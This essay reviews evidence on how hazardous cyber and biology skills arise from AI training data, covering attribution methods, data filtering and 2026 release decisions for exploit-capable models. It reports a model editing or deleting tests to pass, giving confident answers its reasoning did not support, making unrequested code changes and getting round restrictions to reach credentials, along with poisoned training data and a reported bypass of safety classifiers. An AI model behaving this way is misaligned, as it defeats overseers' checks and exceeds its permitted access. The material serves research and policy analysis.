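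In another experiment, the team pretrained one small model on computer code and another on web text, with no arithmetic for either, and neither could solve any of the test problems. Both then had the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, after which the model that had started with code solved 130 problems and the other solved 26. Attribution within the arithmetic stage can't measure the code's contribution because the code came earlier, and a test just before that stage would have shown no difference between the models. The comparison involves only one model of each kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If something similar happens with hacking skill, a developer who looked only at the stage in which the skill appeared would miss part of the cause.

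A developer is therefore likely to learn more from removing whole categories of data than from ranking individual examples. Researchers have run experiments of this kind, mostly in biology, by filtering hazardous subjects out of pretraining data.

### Facts and planted behaviour in larger models

Facts are easier to trace than skills because a particular document can state a fact. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, wrote 3,537 articles about things that don't exist and trained nine open-weight models on them, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They asked the models questions and tried to find the article behind each answer. The best ordinary search method placed a correct source in its top ten results 37 per cent of the time, and a system trained for the task did so 52 per cent of the time. Both methods look for a document that supports the answer, but no document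 supports a skill in that sense, since thousands of examples may each contribute a little.

Attribution can fail simply because many training documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. One popular gradient method recovered a share of about 0.9 of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but below 0.1 when 50 did. The share recovered by an influence-function method fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

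Yu and colleagues traced some of the failure to the loss. Its gradient includes the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next fragment of text. Once the model has learned a fragment well, $p$ is close to 1 and the gradient almost vanishes, even if the fragment states the fact being traced. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring fragments raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, so much of the failure was fixable, at least for facts. Attribution could fail for the same reason when a skill is well practised, but the evidence for a skill may not sit in a few fragments that a researcher can pick out.

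Some methods are very good at finding planted training examples. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed RepT, which represents each example by combining the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the change in that state that would make the first word of the response more likely. They added a small amount of harmful data to ordinary instructions, fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on the mixture, and used the harmful responses to search for the planted examples. On Llama 2, 99.6 per cent of RepT's top 100 results were planted, compared with 42.5 per cent for the next-best method and 5.6 per cent for influence functions.

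Planted examples are unusually easy to find, however, because they share an obvious purpose and differ from everything around them. Jiao and colleagues made a similar search harder. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, then added safe responses to similar requests. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this addition cut the score of a method that compares representations from 0.989 out of 1 to 0.585. The score of a specialised safety classifier, which judges the text without attributing anything, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods had failed to distinguish data about a harmful subject from data that taught harmful behaviour. They could fail in the same way on security data, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it involve much of the same code.

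No method performed best on all of Jiao and colleagues' tasks. When they disguised the wording of facts so that a text search couldn't easily match them, gradient methods beat the search. But for choosing good pretraining data, a simple classifier of educational quality did at least as well as gradient similarity, which needed about ten times as much computation.

The methods also often rank the same data differently. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 of them on 35 fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. Rankings based on gradients were almost uncorrelated with rankings based on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. One method's scores could usually predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, but only when both methods belonged to the same family.

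Their study didn't check the rankings by retraining, so it can't show which methods were right. It does show that the results depend heavily on the method, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick whichever method supports a claim they already want to make. In a dispute like the one over Mythos Preview, an attribution result without a retraining check would settle very little.

### When the model generates its own data

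Developers most need attribution to work for reinforcement learning, because coding agents get much of their practice there. But removing data is more complicated at this stage, because the model learns from its own attempts. Removing a task early in training changes the model, which changes all its later attempts at other tasks. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) identifies this stage as a critical gap in attribution research.

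*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether existing attribution methods could trace a behaviour with a known cause back to its training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter model first learned from ten examples to answer one nonsense word with another. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit by giving a bonus to some of the early attempts that contained the second word. An attribution method should identify the attempts that received the bonus.

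Retraining showed clearly that the behaviour came from the attempts that had earned the bonus. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, leaving those attempts out made the behaviour less common by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out the same number of other attempts made no difference.

The gradient methods mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something, rather than the attempts that taught it the nonsense word. Their precision was about 0.4, compared with 0.09 by chance, but a control that ranked training steps only by gradient size, regardless of the behaviour, also appeared to succeed.

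Scoring each attempt separately gave unstable results. Measures that appeared to work in one run failed in the next, and a new set of attempts from the same snapshot was enough to reverse a positive result. Nautiyal found one signal in the gradient of the nonsense word that held in all three runs. That is encouraging for behaviour that consists of a single word, but a hacking attempt may involve hundreds of actions, and it is much less obvious which of them a researcher should examine.

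### The missing study of hacking skill

The studies that come closest to tracing an offensive skill concern insecure code. Quinzan and colleagues used influence functions to detect batches of prompts that lead a model to write flawed programs. They measured how much the model's parameters would have to change to accommodate each response, and treated unusually large changes as a warning. On models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the method separated contaminated batches from clean ones well when contamination was moderate or high. It does not identify the training data that taught the model to write the flaws. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces malicious code suggestions back to poisoned training files.

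*Taught by the Flawed* (2025) reports a direct training comparison in which models trained only on Python functions without detectable vulnerabilities wrote code that had fewer security problems and worked about as well. This links a category of training data to how safely a model writes code, but not to how well it can attack other people's code, and a model could be excellent at both.

Zhuo and colleagues came closer to tracing a skill to its data by testing a model on hacking competitions before and after training, which measured how much a whole dataset added to its offensive skill. But the dataset was about security, so the gain was unsurprising, and they didn't break it down by type of example.

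The existing methods would be difficult to apply to hacking even with full access to the data. Lee and colleagues could calculate a loss because every arithmetic problem had one correct answer in a fixed layout. But an attack can succeed in many ways, so a model may get better at attacking without becoming more likely to reproduce any particular written solution. The loss on a reference solution could therefore be a poor measure of the skill.

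Frontier models also go through several stages of training with different data and goals, and this makes attribution signals unstable, according to *DebugLM* (2026). Researchers can calculate influence scores for a model with tens of billions of parameters, but checking those scores would take hundreds of retraining runs, which is impractical at that size. Even on models hundreds of times smaller, one competing method in Lee and colleagues' study exceeded a 24-hour limit before finishing the first part of its calculation.

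### Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training

Anthropic did examine Opus 5's training on a large scale, but for a different purpose. It reviewed summaries of roughly 1.5 million episodes (single attempts by the model at a task) from the final phase of training, across thousands of environments. Tools based on Opus 4.8 wrote the summaries and picked out recurring or unusual behaviour. Various Claude models then read about 400 episodes in full, and a person checked the claims that seemed important.

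The reviewers were looking for misbehaviour, such as exploiting loopholes in a task, that might reappear once Opus 5 was in use. The clearest problem they found was that the model tended to give confident answers that its own reasoning didn't support. It also often made unrequested changes to code. Less often, it edited or deleted tests to pass them, or got round a restriction to reach credentials or information it wasn't supposed to have.

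Attackers also get around restrictions, so some of Opus 5's ordinary training may have given it a little practice in doing so. But a summary of an episode records what the model did, not what it learned, and the review doesn't report how often the model got around restrictions.

The same summaries could help with the simpler problem of identifying what Anthropic's exclusion of cyber tasks left in. Counting the episodes that involved finding, triggering or repairing a security flaw would show how much of that work remained in the final phase. The count would not establish what caused the gain, but it would provide an obvious category to remove first in a later retraining experiment.

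## Biology and chemistry: the same question outside software

Biology and chemistry rarely offer the quick, fairly reliable feedback that a model gets from running a program. An experiment can take weeks, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the plan. If quick feedback is what turns ordinary practice into hazardous skill, harmless data should be less of a problem in these sciences. The evidence is thinner than for software, but in biology researchers have removed hazardous subjects from models' pretraining data and measured the effect, which nobody seems to have done for hacking.

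### Repairing a laboratory protocol

A protocol is the written instructions for an experiment, and correcting a faulty one is probably the closest scientific equivalent of fixing a bug. According to *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), the 2025 benchmark BioProBench tests whether models can correct errors in protocols and write new ones.

*LabCompiler* (2026) describes a benchmark that looks more like code repair. Its developers took sound public protocols and planted defects in them, for example by deleting a step that later steps depend on. A model has to find and repair the defect without a list of possible answers and without changing the rest of the protocol. A second set contains real mistakes that experts marked in protocols written by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition.

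The main difference from code repair is how defects are confirmed. *SWE-smith* kept a bug only if it made a test fail. A planted change to a protocol counts as a defect because the original was sound, and nobody runs the experiment to confirm that it fails. The score therefore shows how well a model recovers what an expert would have written. The same is true of *BioPRM* (2026), in which a model judges whether a step or a whole protocol contains a substantive error. *BenchBench-Protocol* is closer to laboratory practice because its 149 tasks are based on changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments.

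Fresh experimental results are scarce. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results for the test from seven academics. By comparison, a program can generate thousands of code-repair tasks. Computational biology is a partial exception, because a computer can instantly score a prediction against existing laboratory measurements.

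OpenAI and Anthropic both test whether models can find mistakes in protocols, but they classify the skill differently. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, a test for which scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used and made up three realistic errors for each. Every model tested in August 2025 scored below 36.4 per cent, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists the test under biological and chemical risk. Anthropic puts its troubleshooting test in a chapter on skills that benefit research and drug development. Both classifications are reasonable because the skill is dual-use.

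No one seems to have published hazard scores from before and after training on protocol repair. The nearest case is a model trained further from GPT-5.5 for the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that the model had stronger beneficial biology skills than GPT-5.5 and that its biological and chemical risk was High but not Critical. That rating is too broad to show how much hazardous skill rose along with useful skill. Some increase in hazardous skill would be unsurprising, since the extra training was itself about biology.

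### General-purpose models in biology

The results for Claude Opus 5 are better, though still indirect, evidence of what general training does. The table gives the model's scores out of 100, from its system card. The first row comes from Anthropic's risk tests, and the others are ordinary science tests.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 45 | 47 | 59 | 56 |
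| Predicting the effects of mutations on proteins | 36.6 | 40.0 | 47.7 | 45.8 |
| Designing proteins | 21.2 | 32.0 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Organic chemistry | 40.6 | 50.4 | 61.6 | 58.9 |
| Extending a laboratory protocol | 60.5 | 62.3 | 78.4 | 68.1 |
| Finding and fixing errors in protocols | 62.3 | 59.6 | 61.1 | 66.7 |

Opus 5 scored at least as well as Mythos 5 on every test except protocol repair. This matters because Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Human experts averaged 22 on the virology questions.

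Opus 5 was a far better programmer than Opus 4.8, yet it gained only 1.5 points at repairing protocols and scored slightly below Sonnet 5, a cheaper model. If practice at repairing code carried over to repairing protocols, the gain would probably have been larger. This is weak evidence against such carryover, since the models could also search the web during the test, and what they found there may have limited their scores.

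One of the risk tests comes closer to isolating general skill. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, gave models measurements for a set of RNA sequences without explaining what the measurements meant. The models had to predict the results for other sequences and design new ones that would score well. On average, Opus 5 did better than three-quarters of the 57 human specialists who took the test, and about as well as Mythos 5. Because the models weren't given the biological background, their scores depend heavily on skill in data analysis and machine learning, which a model could learn from ordinary coding data. Anthropic describes the skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological sequences.

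Still, these gains shouldn't be called a by-product, because Opus 5 may have practised similar problems in training. Anthropic says it left cyber tasks out of that training, but the statement doesn't cover biology. The evidence on chemistry is especially weak, because Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons testing on the model and the organic chemistry score is a poor measure of hazardous skill.

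Anthropic also concluded that Opus 5 was weaker overall than its scores suggest. In a small trial, models had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind one target but not a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other. It repeatedly got stuck checking its own work, and once spent hours on a checking system before it had any results.

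The same habit seems to help Opus 5 with programming, so it may be useful when a test gives a clear answer and harmful when it doesn't. thezvi suggests another explanation: Anthropic avoided training relevant to biological threats as well as hacking. Three runs are too few to choose between these explanations.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound, including at least one for each target.

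The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a 19 per cent success rate in its own experiments. GPT-6.2's success rate doesn't measure the general model alone, because specialised models supplied the chemical sequences and chose which designs to test. In a second experiment, the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, and about two-thirds of the results bound to their targets. This is presumably easier than designing from nothing, since the original antibodies already worked.

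On a computer-scored design benchmark, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than the specialised model RFdiffusion, which scored 27.8 per cent, but an unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7 per cent. General-purpose models are now competitive with specialised ones at some of this work.

らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes a partial explanation from OpenAI, which infers from the models' written reasoning and code that they draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. This fits the general-ability route, but it doesn't identify which training data taught the models to do so. The result can't show whether they had practised protein design.

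SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* provides similar evidence from outside the company. On three of SecureBio's four biology knowledge benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol, another general-purpose model, beat every model the group had previously tested. OpenAI seems to take the possibility of unexpected gains seriously. It tests whether models can invent new methods in computational biology, partly because scientific creativity might open up "threat-relevant avenues of research that are hard to anticipate", according to the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by Turner.

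### Removing a subject from the data

Pretraining data filtering removes selected material before a model trains on it. Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested it on a modest scale in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* by training pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then added examples to the filtered dataset so that both models in a pair trained on the same number.

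Filtering lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25, so the filter removed

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

of the knowledge above chance. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code didn't fall significantly, and neither did scores on ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects most at risk from an overzealous filter. The result is encouraging, but the unfiltered model knew so little to begin with that the filter had only 8.7 points to work on.

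To choose what to remove, Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents. The best was a large model that simply followed written instructions. When they added it to the filter as a second check, the trained model's hazardous score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested filtering the training data of open-weight models. A blocklist of terms cleared about 90 per cent of documents, and a small classifier examined those containing two or more blocked terms. According to EleutherAI's summary, the team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

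The filtering selectively weakened the models on dual-use questions. It was also much harder to undo than safeguards added after pretraining, although later training can restore some of what a filter removes. The filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge, but they could still understand and apply it when it appeared in the prompt.

The effect of filtering on the models most people use is difficult to judge. OpenAI says it filtered the data for its gpt-oss models, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Stella Biderman, a *Deep Ignorance* researcher, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

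Developers of specialised biology models have also filtered training data. Evo 2 was trained on DNA, and *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) gives the size of its dataset as 8.8 trillion tokens. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. There seems to be no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so the effect of the exclusion is unknown. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed many viral proteins from its training data. The model became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but otherwise changed little.

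In the most thorough follow-up, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins. The two largest models also became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins. Performance on other proteins barely changed.

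Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026) had already found this pattern in language models, using a method that removes individual fragments of text instead of whole documents. A larger model learns more from hazardous data, so removing that data reduces what it learns by more.

Maiwald and colleagues measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. They withheld the trained models and the filtered data because of the risk of misuse.

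### Rare knowledge and ordinary skills

A filter works well when a small, recognisable set of documents contains the hazardous knowledge and nothing else in the data can replace it. This is often true of a rare technical fact. But a model can learn the habit of forming a guess, testing it and revising it from almost any debugging session, even if a developer removes every document about hacking.

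Even a fact is hard to filter out when many documents state it. A filter that catches 49 of 50 such documents may achieve little. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with general scientific ability, which helps both legitimate researchers and attackers. They leave open how precisely a filter can target the harmful part.

The protein experiments allow a fairly direct test of this argument. Maiwald and colleagues compared how much models improved at predicting mutations as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. Performance is measured as a correlation with laboratory results. The share of the improvement that survives filtering is

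$$R = \frac{\text{improvement with filtering}}{\text{improvement without filtering}}.$$

$R$ is near 0 if the skill depends on the removed data and near 1 if models learn it just as well from the rest. For viral proteins, the filtered models improved by 0.071 and the unfiltered ones by 0.196, so $R$ was 0.36. For other proteins, it was 0.99.

Harmless data therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement on viral proteins, although the 95 per cent interval runs from 13 to 60 per cent. Some of that third may have come from close relatives of viral proteins, which this version of the filter left in. The estimate is still one of the few direct measurements of how much ordinary data contributes to a potentially hazardous skill.

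In the two largest sizes, filtering harmed predictions of how well a virus would function more than predictions of whether its proteins would be stable. Stability presumably depends on physical principles that apply to all proteins, so a model can learn more about it from other data. When the researchers removed only some families of virus, the damage was mostly confined to those families. Both results are consistent with filtering working best on knowledge specific to a topic.

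These results don't show that filtering would work equally well on a general-purpose model. A protein model is trained only on sequences, whereas a language model can also learn from textbooks, research papers and code. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Using only its own reasoning and knowledge, it outperformed a simple application of ESM-2, the type of protein model that Maiwald and colleagues studied. Leaving viral sequences out of specialised models' training data may therefore do little to limit general-purpose models.

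The evidence from software fits the argument but is less direct. Opus 5 became much better at building exploits without cyber tasks in its training. However, Anthropic doesn't say that it also filtered security writing out of the pretraining data, which might have had a larger effect than leaving out the tasks.

Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is a partial counterexample, because filtering out worked examples eliminated a skill that the models had built from ordinary exercises. But this required removing useful arithmetic lessons, and the equivalent in software might be removing ordinary debugging.

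The choice of test may also make filtering look more effective than it is. Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which reward recall of facts, and facts are the easiest thing for a filter to remove. A filtered model might do badly on such questions but still design experiments or analyse data well when given reference material. A stronger test would give filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model long, harmless research tasks with the same reference material, and measure how much of the performance gap remained.

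## Release decisions after an unplanned gain in skill

Leaving a subject out of the training data can weaken a skill, but it did not stop Opus 5 from becoming much better at building exploits. A developer whose model turns out more dangerous than planned still has to decide who may use it, for which tasks and under what supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI both made several such decisions about hacking skill in 2026, and they reached similar arrangements from different principles.

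### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it offered the model only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of these organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

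Anthropic restricted the model because of its skill at building exploits, but this doesn't seem to have reversed an earlier plan for a general release. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous skills, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Anthropic chose the restricted launch after feedback from a smaller group of early users. Graham expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 18 months, so the restriction could give defenders at most a head start.

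In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie object that Anthropic, a private company, was deciding alone which critical systems would be defended first. They add that Anthropic published impressive successes without saying how often the model raised false alarms. Most of the early partners were large makers of widely used software. Schneier and Lie worry more about medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks, whose software the model probably handles less well. An attacker who understands such a system could make up for this with their own knowledge, while the specialists who might defend it had no access to the model.

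Schneier and Lie don't want Anthropic to release the model to everyone, and they regard the decision to hold it back as a sign of seriousness. They ask for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for researchers.

Anthropic addressed part of the criticism on 2 June by extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covers industries including power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic still chose the members. The company also acknowledges that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, and a head start helps much less if the fixes don't arrive before attackers catch up.

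### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards, to the Glasswing partners.

Fable 5 relies on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic says the coverage is this broad because the knowledge is dual-use, so a question that helps a security professional could also help an attacker. It deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless requests, and says they trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It also keeps business customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse spread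 over many requests.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train its models for the gene-therapy virus task that Opus 5 later did well on, but the Mythos models still outperformed specialised protein models at it. Anthropic cites this result in explaining why most biology and chemistry questions put to Fable 5 would go to the weaker model. Much of the inconvenience therefore fell on researchers with harmless questions.

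The speed of the release is a reason for suspicion. In its 2 June post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed strong enough safeguards. A week later it said its own were ready. The work must have been well advanced by 2 June, because Anthropic had doubled the staff on it during the month before launch, but the company doesn't explain what changed in that week. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks) in more than 1,000 hours of searching, though AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

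Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the reported bypass as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the directive's standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

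If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. The government still had some reason to worry, because the case for releasing Fable 5 at all depended on its safeguards, and nobody could yet be sure how far the bypass extended. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government.

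Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This would be expected if repairing software and attacking it share their first steps. A classifier given only those steps has little evidence to distinguish the two. Developers have similar trouble deciding which repair tasks to leave out of training.

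False alarms have since become less frequent. In early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic counted about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1 and said the protection was equally robust, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic has released better Opus models since Opus 4.8 but still sends blocked cyber requests to it, presumably because that model rarely manages to finish an exploit.

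### OpenAI's ratings and trusted access

OpenAI rates hazardous skills under its Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a High rating roughly means that a model could remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a Critical model, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and turn them into exploits without step-by-step human direction. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, when only OpenAI's own staff and systems can use the model.

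OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's automated monitors for suspicious activity can interfere with legitimate security work, so the programme gives more freedom to people who verify their identity. In April, with GPT-5.4 rated High and stronger models on the way, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had deliberately trained for more cyber skill and fewer refusals.

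OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". With Glasswing, Anthropic was more or less making that decision centrally. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

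An identity check establishes who someone is but reveals little about what they intend. OpenAI responds that identity is only one signal. It also monitors use, and it may limit access where it can't see what people are doing, for example when they reach the model through another company's platform. That supervision became less direct in June. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began letting approved security vendors build GPT-5.5, with trusted access, into the products they sell. OpenAI vets the vendors, but the vendors' customers benefit from the model.

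On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unfinished model Astra was Critical, and paused some of the work on it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) says that the pause affected internal work and that OpenAI also delayed the wider release. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for caution: the early evidence about Astra, and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company promised more secure research environments, more monitoring of models' written reasoning and more work on alignment.

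OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). The company announced a broad release, but Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reports that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) adds that the released version was limited to defensive uses, and that OpenAI would release advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

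OpenAI released Astra only about four weeks after the first warning. That may have been enough time, but InfoQ notes that the system card reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning. This is worrying because the model had also become more dangerous, and one of OpenAI's responses in August had been to do more of this monitoring. OpenAI replies that Astra has stronger safeguards than earlier models.

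The Critical rating itself looks reasonable. AISI said its results on Zero Energy supported that rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not defeat fully hardened targets, which fits the definition of Critical less well. But a developer with mixed evidence does better to assume the higher level.

In August, OpenAI had treated hacking skill as a reason to slow down, but by November it was also training for that skill on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from 5 November, introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within limits that the researcher sets. With this model, OpenAI was offering more hacking skill to approved customers.

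The table compares what the public and approved users got at each release.

| Release | Public access | Approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | None | The full model |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | None, but ordinary GPT-5.4 with safeguards | A more permissive model with extra cyber training |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Fable 5, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards |
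| Opus 5, July | Opus 5, with some cyber tasks blocked | A version with fewer security restrictions |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Defensive cyber uses | Advanced functions, opened in stages |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | Fable 5.2, with safeguards | Mythos 5.2, by application |

Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's position by accepting applications instead of only choosing partners. Pogorelec reports that the company also lets business customers use Mythos 5.2 through its code-scanning product without joining the verification programme. This resembles OpenAI's arrangement with security vendors, since a product that only scans for flaws and tracks them gives users less freedom than direct access to the model would.

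### Source code allowed, compiled code blocked

Anthropic made a different compromise for Opus 5, because the model was good at building exploits but was also meant for everyday use. The public can use it to search for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, along with exploit building and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to test its defences.

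Anthropic's stated reason is that searches of compiled programs are more likely to come from malicious users. This is plausible because a company checking its own product normally has the source, whereas someone attacking a commercial product often has only the compiled version. But Anthropic gives no supporting figures in the launch post, and the rule would affect honest users even if most of these requests were malicious.

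Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's. That would be a large benefit for programmers, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the narrower classifiers would miss.

Defenders without the source code lose the most. A hospital that wants to check a medical device before connecting it to its network usually has only the compiled software, as does an independent researcher examining a home router. Malware analysts and companies that have lost the source of an old program can't use the permitted route either. Manufacturers can search their own code freely, so the line favours companies that make software over customers who want to check it.

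Several of these defenders work in the fields that Schneier and Lie thought Glasswing had neglected. They can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, whose existing members got a less restricted Opus 5 immediately. OpenAI took the opposite view of compiled code for its own vetted users, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes the analysis of compiled software as one of GPT-5.4-Cyber's main additions. So professionals who can prove who they are can do this work. A hobbyist, a student or a small organisation with no security staff is less likely to apply, and some of them would have made useful reports of flaws.

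This line restricts attackers less when they target open-source projects, because everyone has the source. They can search it for vulnerabilities with Opus 5, although the classifiers should stop them from building an exploit. Anthropic accepted that risk to keep vulnerability searches available to the many people who maintain such projects.

A stricter line would have denied those maintainers a useful tool, and a looser one would have helped people attack commercial software. I think the choice is defensible, mainly because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers without retraining the model if they block too many honest analysts or miss too many attacks.

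### Open weights

None of these measures work once a developer has published a model's weights. Anthropic shut Fable 5 down within hours of the government's order and brought it back with a new classifier less than three weeks later. Nobody can recall a model from private computers or monitor how people use it there. Users can also train it further so that it stops refusing requests. Any protection for an open-weight model therefore depends on what the developer decides before release.

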